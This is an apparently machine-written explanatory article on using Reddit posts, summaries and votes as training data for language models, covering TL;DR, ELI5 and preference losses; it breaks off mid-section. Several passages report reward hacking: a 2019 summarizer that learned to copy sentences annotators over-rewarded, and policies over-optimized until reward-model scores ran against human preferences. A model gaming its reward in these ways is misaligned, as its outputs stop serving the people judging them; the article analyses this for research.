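# Reddit posts and votes as preference and fine-tuning data for language models

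## How Reddit posts and votes become training data

Reddit is a discussion website divided into subreddits, forums on particular topics with their own rules, moderators and readers. Users post questions, stories and links, reply to one another, and vote contributions up or down. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used this writing and voting to train language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reddit has over 23 billion posts and comments in more than 100,000 active communities, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*, an article on the company's third quarter of 2025. Readers have already voted on much of this text, which makes it interesting to people who build training data. But a score adds up the votes of a crowd, and it may not show which of two replies a person would find more helpful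 after reading both, which is what a model builder usually wants to know.

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford use a thread from r/AskCulinary, a subreddit for cooking questions, as the sample record for their Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the thread, a user who has been using tweezers to break down about ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds asks for a better way. One commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to free citrus segments from their connective tissue, and wonders whether a shorter soak would loosen the seeds. Another says that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enzyme comment has a score of 40 and the stain comment has a score of 10.

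The question alone can serve as a prompt, a text that a model in training must respond to. The enzyme comment can serve as a demonstration, a human-written reply for the model to imitate. The two comments make a preference pair, with the enzyme comment marked as better because 40 is more than 10. This pair is easy to judge because the stain comment hardly addresses the question, so the label matters less here than it would if both replies were competent.

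Some projects use only the posts. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for instance, drew 10,444 training questions from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. Others also use the comments and votes. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental-health support, treats Reddit posts as queries, uses comment scores to build post-and-response examples for the model to imitate, and forms preference pairs from comments within the same thread. It also adds pairs that label one of the top two human comments as the better reply and a model's own output as the worse one. Reddit users didn't vote on the model's output, so these added pairs rest on the assumption that a top comment is better. The full set has 4,390 pairs.

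### Votes and scores

Reddit shows a score for each post and comment, which Stanford defines as upvotes minus downvotes plus one. A comment with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 9, as does one with 500 upvotes and 492 downvotes. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a score of two as meaning two more upvotes than downvotes, which guarantees that at least one person besides the author found the contribution appropriate. The two descriptions are consistent if the extra one in Stanford's formula is an upvote that Reddit automatically credits to the author.

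Scores are not directly comparable across forums, because a score of 40 may be high in a quiet forum but ordinary in a busy one. Reddit also puts the highest-scored comments at the top of a thread by default, as the introductory guide *What Is Reddit?* explains, so a comment's score partly determines who will read it next and could vote on it.

### Imitation

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training procedure adjusts the model to lower

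$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training aims to make the model assign the highest possible probability to each token of the human reply, given the prompt and the reply so far.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and harmlessly choosing one synonym over another, and that it trains the model to imitate every demonstration in the data, including poor ones. Votes can help with the second problem if they are used to select the training texts. Fan, Jernite and colleagues did this by using the highest-scored answer to each question as the text to imitate. But this leaves out the lower-scored answers, so the model never learns how they differed from the top one.

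### Comparison

Preference pairs keep the loser. The usual way to exploit them is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number for the reply's quality. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and added a final layer with one numerical output. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, did much the same for short stories. Both groups train with a loss that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into a probability,

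$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the enzyme comment 2.5 and the stain comment 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted preference is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the two rewards were swapped, the gap would be −1, the prediction 0.27, and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If the model has ordered these two replies sensibly, a wrong label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as a correct one would.

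The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101 and 100 give the same loss as 2.5 and 1.5. Because the loss doesn't fix the average reward, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The size of the Reddit scores is also lost unless the builder filters or weights the pairs first, because scores of 40 and 10 produce the same label as scores of 11 and 10.

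What the 73% means depends on how the pairs were labeled. If paid annotators chose between the comments, it is the estimated chance that an annotator picks the enzyme comment. If the labels came from comparing Reddit scores, it is the estimated chance that the enzyme comment ends up with the higher score, among pairs that passed the builder's filters. The formula is the same in both cases, and you can't tell from the training run which kind of label was used.

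Once the reward model exists, the language model writes replies, the reward model grades them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher grades. Stiennon and colleagues used one called PPO (proximal policy optimization) and maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which it started, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that start. Without the penalty the model could wander off into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its grades mean little.

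Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal with no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the derivation. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

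$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

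The language model is now its own reward model, and a reply's reward measures how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two replies of 100 tokens each, suppose the chosen reply has become about 5% more likely per token and the rejected one about 5% less likely. The two logarithms then differ by roughly 10, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a reward gap of 1, so the prediction is again 73% and the loss 0.31.

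*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than those of existing methods, including PPO, with hardly any tuning. It leaves open how well models trained this way handle unfamiliar inputs compared with models trained using an explicit reward model. The method is convenient for someone with a file of Reddit pairs because the file can go straight into training, but it doesn't change what the labels mean.

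### The price of a comparison

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons. He says that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, that much of the first batches is thrown away, and that contracts often restrict the buyer from releasing the data.

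Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI recruited annotators through a freelancing platform and two labelling services. They paid the annotators by the hour, put them through paid training, and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The training set took thousands of annotator hours to produce. The team published 64,832 comparisons.

The Stanford dataset contains 385,563 pairs, about six times as many, and its makers didn't have to hire people to compare comments because Reddit readers had already voted on them. A thread with ten comments can supply up to 45 pairs, although pairs that share comments carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. Fein and colleagues describe the dataset as an attempt to avoid the cost of collecting human preferences, and they take the same approach in their own work on stories.

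### The main datasets

Five datasets account for most of the work on Reddit supervision. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs posts with short summaries by the people who wrote them. ELI5 takes questions and answers from r/explainlikeimfive, and WritingPrompts takes stories from the subreddit of that name. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018), which introduced WritingPrompts, reports removing bot posts, deleted posts, moderators' comments and anything under 30 words, but describes no filter on votes. For this reason, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), a later comparison of human and machine writing, called the stories the noisiest of its three human-written sources. Of the five datasets, only Stanford Human Preferences and LitBench turn scores into preference pairs.

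| Dataset | Who wrote the text | Who supplied the label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Reddit users wrote the posts and the reference summaries; language models wrote many of the summaries in the comparisons | **Paid annotators**, who compared two summaries of a post; votes played no part in the label | 123,169 posts with summaries; 64,832 comparisons |
| ELI5 | Reddit users | No preference label; votes select the answer to imitate | about 272,000 questions |
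| WritingPrompts | Reddit users | No label | 303,358 stories |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit voters, through scores and posting times | 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits |
| LitBench | Reddit users | Reddit voters, through upvotes and posting times | 43,827 training pairs; 2,480 test pairs |

The preference labels in the Reddit TL;DR benchmark come from paid annotators. The original 2017 collection pairs each Reddit post with its author's summary and contains no comparisons between summaries. OpenAI paid people to make those comparisons in 2020. The source of the labels is easy to get wrong: *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) still uses "Reddit TL;DR" as a standard test of preference training, but cites the 2017 collection as its source. A good result on TL;DR is therefore evidence about annotators' judgments of summaries of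 Reddit posts, not evidence that Reddit votes make good labels.

### A crowd's score and a reader's choice

Votes are arguably better than a paid comparison, because individual judgments are noisy and pooling them removes some of the noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. A comment with several hundred votes pools far more than three judgments.

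Those three annotators, however, all compared the same two summaries, while Reddit voters react to one comment at a time, may never see the one it is paired with, and can see how earlier readers voted. In its description of the dataset, Stanford calls the labels collective preferences, in contrast to the individual preferences in a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and warns that independent votes might have produced different labels.

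Individual readers also disagree with one another. In the TL;DR training data, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and on one subset of comparisons the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Votes therefore can't be expected to match a given reader's choice every time, and a fairer test compares how often they do with how often two readers agree on the same pairs. Reward models trained on paid data also usually learn from the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, where they ask whose values end up in the result.

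Some recent evidence suggests that a reward model can get better at predicting votes without getting better at recognizing good replies. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from Reddit engagement and was then used to train language models with PPO. One variant also received the subreddit's name and the time of posting. It predicted outcomes on Reddit better, but as a general-purpose reward it eroded the gains achieved with the version that lacked this information. This is probably because where and when someone posts affects the votes without making the text any better. This is only one experiment, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to any vote-based label.

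The usual ways of checking a model may miss such a gap. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes preference pairs from the Stanford dataset and evaluates the trained models with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford trained on the same dataset and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. If Reddit voters favour something that a careful reader would not, the training labels and SteamSHP are likely to share the error, and the measured improvement will look real.

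## Post summaries written by their authors: the TL;DR data

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" and a summary of a sentence or two. Developers can train a model to summarize by using the post as the prompt and the summary as the demonstration, without hiring writers. Neither the summaries nor the preference labels that OpenAI later added are based on votes. The data is still relevant to whether votes can substitute for a reader's judgment, because OpenAI measured how often careful, paid readers agree when they compare the same two texts.

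Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) collected these summaries on a large scale in *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization*. They used pattern matching to find the marker in a crawl of Reddit, removed texts by bots, and split each remaining text into content and summary. The reported number of pairs ranges from three million, in slides from Webis (2019), the research group behind the corpus, to about four million in the paper. The corpus's page on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, lists 3,848,330.

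The Reddit summaries were appealing because their authors mostly put the point in their own words. The reference summaries in common use at the time were largely extractive (they reused wording from the source), so a model could do well by copying. But Webis called the Reddit summaries noisy and noted that nobody had tightly controlled what type of summary each author wrote. An author can state the facts, repeat the question, or make a joke for people who have just read the post.

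### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took the posts from this corpus and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize them. For each post, annotators from the labelling company Scale AI saw four candidate summaries and picked the best. The team trained a reward model on these choices by treating the probability of picking candidate $b$ as

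$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

which becomes the Bradley-Terry formula if there are only two candidates. They then trained the language model with PPO against this reward, and kept sending its latest summaries to the annotators until they had about 60,000 labels. The main version of the method used only the posts and ignored the authors' summaries.

Annotators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the post authors' own on 96% of posts. This worried the researchers, who examined the output and found that the model was copying whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. They had also tested a trivial baseline that returns the first three sentences of the post. This baseline beat the authors' summaries 97% of the time and the trained model by 55% to 45%.

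The instructions partly explain the copying, since they told annotators to mark down information that wasn't in the post but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always true to its source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on the post authors' summaries and 6 from the original GPT-2. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and those summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced copying.

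That doesn't explain why annotators also preferred three copied sentences to a summary by the person who wrote the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators used copying as a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. The agreement figures weakly support this. Two researchers chose the same candidate out of four 61% of the time, two annotators 46%, and a researcher and an annotator only 38%, compared with 25% by chance. We would expect this pattern if the annotators shared a shortcut that the researchers did not. But the gap between 46% and 38% is not much larger than its margin of error, and the paper's main text gives the agreement between researchers and annotators as 46% too.

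The model copied selectively. It reproduced a post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any preference training, so this is weak evidence that the reward model had learned which sentences matter.

### From three million posts to 123,169

A year later Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, started from a version of the corpus with about three million posts. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and extracted the summaries again with more careful rules. They dropped comments, follow-ups whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", and posts on subjects such as suicide. They kept only posts of at most 512 tokens from a whitelist of subreddits they thought a general reader would understand. This left 287,790 posts.

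The team then removed posts whose summaries were profane, were follow-up notes, or were shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about 4% of the starting corpus. They kept using the larger set of posts for reinforcement learning, which requires posts to summarize but no human summaries.

The length limits exist because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and readers comparing two summaries may prefer it for that reason. If most authors had written 15 tokens and the model wrote 45, nobody could tell whether the model summarized better or just wrote more. Keeping the authors' summaries between 24 and 48 tokens gives enough overlap to compare summaries of similar length. The team had also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower than the kept ones on average. Under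 the Bradley-Terry formula, a summary scored 0.5 lower would win about 38% of direct comparisons. The human baseline in this dataset is therefore somewhat better than an ordinary TL;DR.

The whitelist of 29 subreddits skewed the data heavily toward relationships. r/relationships alone supplies 54% of the training posts, and together with r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps it supplies about 65%. r/Cooking supplies 114 posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the domain is narrow, but report that their models also wrote good summaries of news articles without being trained on news.

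### Training on comparisons

The team first used supervised learning to fine-tune models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on the Reddit authors' summaries. They then gave annotators pairs of summaries to compare, drawn from several sources, including the current model, earlier models and the Reddit authors. About 28,000 of the comparisons, a little under half, included the post author's own summary.

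Before reading the post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. They judged each summary by how well it would inform someone who could read only the summary. After each batch of labels, the team trained a new reward model on all the labels so far and used its scores as the reward for training the language model with PPO.

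Much of the 2020 labeling process was a response to the copying problem. The 2019 project had collected labels continuously while the model trained, so a careless annotator's labels might already have influenced the reward model before anyone noticed. In 2020 the team collected labels in large batches, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the worst performers.

Annotators preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, it was roughly 70%. In a separate exercise, annotators gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, 23% of the authors' summaries, and 20% of those from an imitation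 model of the same size. The largest improvement was in coverage of the post's important points.

The trained models did write close to the upper length limit, so the team estimated how much of the advantage came from length. They fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, using the identity of the two systems and the log ratio of the two lengths. This amounts to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{L_A}{L_B}\right),$$

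where $s$ is a system's strength, $L$ is the length of its summary and $\gamma$ is the weight that length carries. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate then falls to about 65%, and length turns out to explain about a third of its advantage over the imitation model. The reward model had picked up the same taste. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, it preferred the improved version between 63% and 66% of the time, while human judges did so 76% of the time.

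Copying did not return with the larger model. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post, slightly fewer than for the imitation model. Extractive baselines, which had easily beaten the authors' own summaries in 2019, now did poorly with annotators. The two projects also differ in that the 2019 team allowed summaries of up to 75 tokens and filtered the authors' summaries less strictly. Still, I think annotators most likely stopped favoring copied summaries because of the change in how they worked.

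The reward model could still be over-optimized despite the better labels. The team used an earlier version of it to train a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to annotators' preferences.

### How often the judges agreed

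On pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4) of the time, so an annotator matched a researcher about as well as a second researcher did. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from details that one reader missed, although people who discuss a case also tend to converge for social reasons.

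Annotators also agreed less often as the models improved. Pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time when comparing two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, but 60% of the time (±6 points) when comparing two by the model trained on comparisons. A plausible reason is that two good summaries of the same short post may differ only in what they leave out.

Suppose that every pair has one better summary, and that each judge picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so the 72% agreement in the training data implies that $p$ is about 0.83. The majority of three such judges would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth judge 78% of the time. The team observed 77% agreement between the majority of three annotators and a researcher. The assumptions are crude, since some pairs are harder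 than others, but the match suggests that these annotators made fairly independent mistakes, unlike readers who vote after seeing a running total.

The team also found that removing doubtful labels usually made the reward model worse. Labels from unsure annotators were less useful than confident ones but still helped, and excluding annotators with lower agreement rates brought no improvement either. This is encouraging for people who work with cheap labels, as long as the errors are random. If the errors all lean the same way, as they seem to have in 2019, adding more labels will only reinforce them in the model.

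These are individual judgments, but the annotators were selected and trained to apply Stiennon and colleagues' standards for a good summary rather than their own taste. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices predicts how a small group of contractors would apply OpenAI's idea of a good summary. This is different from predicting what r/relationships would vote for, and arguably also from predicting which summary best conveys what the person who wrote the post wanted to get across.

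### What the authors' summaries are worth

The authors' summaries are weak as demonstrations because they sit directly below the post. An author can leave out anything the reader has just seen, while the annotators' standard assumes a reader who has not seen the post. In one post in the dataset, a 20-year-old is about to go on his first ever date, at the beach. He mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years but that they never went on dates. His own summary opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which someone who hadn't read the post would probably take to mean that he had just left a long relationship. The model trained on comparisons wrote that he was going on his first ever date and would be cycling there.

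Other summaries are more like notes than prose. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that begins "long relationship; fell in love with another person; admitted it". A reader can follow this, but a model that imitates it will learn to write fragments.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, measured the weakness of Reddit authors' own summaries. They hired experienced annotators through Surge AI to write an ideal summary of each post in at most 48 tokens. Human judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit authors' 72% of the time, give or take about 3 points.

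If the Bradley-Terry model holds across the two studies, a system that beats the Reddit authors 70% of the time would win about 48% of comparisons with the hired writers. The studies used different judges, so the figure is only a rough guide, but "better than the human summaries" in the 2020 results seems to mean about as good as a careful paid writer.

Scheurer and colleagues then used the hired writers' summaries as the opponent for several models. Their own method starts with a summary from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-001. An annotator describes its most important fault in words, the model writes five revisions, and the same model picks the revision that best takes the comment into account. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on the chosen revisions. These are the win rates with 5,000 training examples:

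| System | Win rate against hired writers |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 with no further training | 22.5% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on text-davinci-001's first attempts | 27.3% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the hired writers' summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 31.3% ± 1.7 |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% ± 1.9 |

GPT-3 did slightly better when fine-tuned on the revisions than on the hired writers' summaries, even though judges rated the writers' summaries higher. The gap at 5,000 examples is small relative to the margins of error, but the team saw the same order with 100 and 1,000 examples. They suggest that the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to imitate, and the training losses support this. Paying for better demonstrations may bring only modest gains, at least with a few thousand examples. The large jump in the last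 row came from adding a model trained on comparisons, although that result is from a separate round of judging with different competing summaries.

The Reddit summaries were still useful as a starting point. In the 2019 experiments, models that went through supervised fine-tuning on the authors' summaries before reinforcement learning copied whole sentences only 6% of the time, compared with 71% for those that didn't, because they had learned to paraphrase. But paraphrasing introduced errors in these GPT-2 models, and only 11 of the 30 summaries checked were accurate. The larger models of 2020 could paraphrase without inventing as much. Fine-tuning on the authors' summaries taught them the form of a TL;DR, and training on the comparisons then taught them what to include.

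### Why researchers kept using it

The TL;DR dataset has lasted because it suits research on training methods, even though it consists of relationship posts with mediocre summaries. Huang and colleagues point out that the short texts make training faster, and that a bad summary usually has a fault that is easy to find, such as an invented fact. It is harder to judge 800 lines of generated code. The posts, their authors' summaries and the comparisons are also public, so researchers can start a new method from the same data as the old ones.

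They used it to openly reproduce the 2020 results with Pythia, a family of publicly released language models. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each, and found, as OpenAI had, that larger models gave better reward models and better final summaries. Their two larger models also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

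Much of their paper documents details that can spoil a replication. Many programs use the same special token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to equal length. Since training code ignores padding, it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. On a task where length sways the judges, this mistake could distort a comparison between two training methods. The paper also notes that the code shortens prompts of more than 512 tokens by removing the last paragraph. In the paper's example, this removes the end of the story, which the summary by the post's author may well mention, so the model could learn to state details that are missing from its prompt.

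The reported size of the dataset varies. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on a released training split of 92,858 comparisons, while the 2020 paper reports 64,832. They also counted 241 pairings of summary sources in the validation data, compared with 47 in the training data. Validation accuracy on TL;DR therefore partly measures how well a reward model handles summaries from systems that were absent from its training data.

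In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether the task needed paid annotators. They had an existing language model compare the summaries, then trained one system on its labels and another on human labels. Human evaluators preferred each system to a supervised baseline about 70% of the time and showed no preference between the two. The result is useful to anyone who cannot afford human annotation, though a good summary is fairly easy to recognize in this task. The paper that introduced DPO also used TL;DR as a test, as did *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* in 2026.

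### Reading a TL;DR win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's output to another's, but papers on this task measure it differently. In the 2020 study, trained annotators compared the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit authors. Huang and colleagues also compared against the Reddit authors' summaries but used GPT-3.5, a language model, as the judge. The roughly 70% in *RLAIF* is a win rate against a fine-tuned model. Two figures of 70% from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Even against the same Reddit authors, a higher win rate may not indicate a better model. Nobody would choose the 2019 copying model over the 2020 models, yet its win rate against the Reddit authors is much higher than theirs.

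The number is most informative when comparing two training methods that use the same starting model, labels and judge and produce summaries of similar length. A clear difference is then decent evidence that one method makes better use of the labels on short, informal English posts, mostly about relationships. The result may not carry over to long documents or to questions with a correct answer. If the judge is a language model, researchers should also compare a sample of its choices with people's, because a method can score higher by matching the judge's biases.

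A high win rate against the Reddit authors' summaries is weak evidence that a current model summarizes well. Forum users wrote those summaries of their own posts in under 49 tokens, and hired writers already beat them most of the time. The posts and summaries have also been public for years, so a recent model's pretraining data may well include them.

Win rates against the Reddit authors' summaries also separate models poorly when they are close to 100%. Suppose one model beats the authors 95% of the time, and a second model beats the first in 60% of direct comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the second model would beat the authors about 96.6% of the time. An evaluation with several hundred posts could easily miss that difference, so it makes more sense to compare the two models directly.

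## Answers and stories as text to imitate: ELI5 and WritingPrompts

The TL;DR data doesn't use votes, but a model trained on ELI5 learns to write the answer that got the highest score. Votes don't have to be as accurate for this as they do for preference pairs, because the comments that pass the filter only have to be good enough to imitate. It matters little whether the top comment is really better than the second.

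### Building ELI5

Fan and colleagues wanted long answers to open questions, at a time when the answers in most question-answering datasets were short phrases. They chose r/explainlikeimfive because its answers are supposed to make sense on their own and use simple language, which is easier to model. They took threads up to July 2018 and kept questions that had a score of at least two and at least one answer with a score of at least two. Questions average 42 words, since many people add a paragraph about what they want to know, and answers average 131.

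An answer can meet the low threshold of two and still be wrong, so the team read 500 random pairs from the training set. They judged 94.5% of the answers correct. About 90% were correct and included an explanation.

Each question comes with web text that a system can use to look up facts. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the 100 pages most relevant to each question, excluding Reddit. These pages contained about 200,000 words per question, far more than the models of the time could read. The researchers split the pages into sentences and scored each one by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, which measures shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They joined 15 of the closest passages, with a sentence of context on either side, into a support document averaging 858 words. In the sample of 500, 65% of these documents contained the full answer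 and 92% contained something relevant.

The team used TF-IDF again to split the questions into 237,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. The validation and test sets contain only questions with no close neighbour in the dataset, because a model might otherwise do well by remembering an answer to a similar question.

In the original human evaluation, crowdworkers preferred the Reddit answer to the output of every model at least 85.5% of the time. The best model was trained on the same data to do several tasks, such as filling in missing words, as well as answering questions. Workers preferred its answers 57% of the time to those of a system that copied sentences from the support document. But when the researchers checked a smaller sample against the documents, they found 40% of the copied answers accurate and only 19% of the model's. The model's answers were more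 often relevant to the question (84% against 68%), which may explain the workers' preference. The workers didn't have the documents, so false statements on the right topic were hard for them to catch.

### Building WritingPrompts

Angela Fan had built WritingPrompts a year earlier with Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin. They used Reddit's official API to download three years of posts from r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. Prompts average 28 words and stories average 735, and the dataset contains about 200 million words of fiction in total. They cut stories off at 1,000 words for their own experiments.

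They held out 5% of the prompts for validation and another 5% for testing. Splitting by prompt is safer than splitting by story because a prompt can have many stories, and splitting by story could test a model on prompts it saw in training.

The WritingPrompts dataset keeps several stories for the same prompt with no reported vote filter, so a story that readers ignored counts as much as the one at the top of the thread. This is easier to defend for fiction than for explanations, because a premise has no single correct continuation and a model trained on five different stories for it learns something about the range of possible replies.

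Models in 2018 tended to ignore the prompt and write any plausible story. To measure this, Fan and colleagues asked judges to match three generated stories to their three prompts, which were shuffled. In a second test, five judges compared each of 400 pairs of stories. They preferred stories from a system that first generated a prompt and then wrote from it to stories from a system that used no prompt, by 67% to 33%. The second test didn't include human stories, so it didn't measure how far the models were from the writing they imitated.

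### Choosing which comments to keep

A dataset builder first has to decide whether to keep only the top comment or every comment above some score. In ELI5, 63% of questions had at least one more answer that met the threshold, and Fan and colleagues point out that these could have doubled the training data. Their models were still improving as the data grew, which is a reason to keep more answers. But people who answer late have often read the earlier answers and add only what those left out. Such a comment can be excellent in its thread but a poor example to imitate, because the model sees it without the rest of the discussion. Keeping every good comment also gives busy threads more weight in training.

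The builder also has to choose whether to select answers by absolute score or by rank within the thread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three answers in a busy thread score 900, 300 and 150, and the three in a quiet thread score 6, 4 and 1. A threshold of 100 keeps every answer from the busy thread and none from the quiet one, although the quiet thread's best answer may be just as good. Taking the top answer from each thread fixes this, but it also keeps an answer from threads where all of them are wrong. ELI5 combines the two methods by applying a low threshold first and then taking the highest-scoring answer. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did much the same with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but required the top answer to score at least 10.

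The text itself needs cleaning because fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token of a demonstration, including the parts that only make sense on a forum. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) gives an example from a model trained on ELI5. When asked why almost all boats are white, the model gave a long answer and then added "Edit: I forgot to mention that the other answers" were also true, although there were no other answers and it had not edited anything.

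Greetings cause a similar problem. A model that learns from comments opening with "Hi, chemist here" may start to claim a profession. Links are worse, since a model without web access can only imitate the look of an address and will probably invent one. If an answer is mostly a link, removing the link leaves little to learn from. Edits need more care because some correct a mistake in the comment. Deleting such an edit would leave the mistake in the training data, so it is safer to drop the whole comment.

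Zhou and colleagues filtered Stack Exchange answers, dropping those under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, those written in the first person, and those that referred to other answers. They also removed links and images. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the models' replies for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. The unfiltered set lacked both the quality and style filters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the votes contributed. ChatGPT may also have favoured replies that sounded like its own.

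### Why ELI5 scores mislead

Krishna and colleagues concluded that ELI5 scores meant very little after examining their own system, which led the public ranking in April 2021. The ranking is part of KILT, a benchmark whose version of ELI5 has 1,507 validation questions and 600 test questions. For each question, the system finds seven passages on Wikipedia and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

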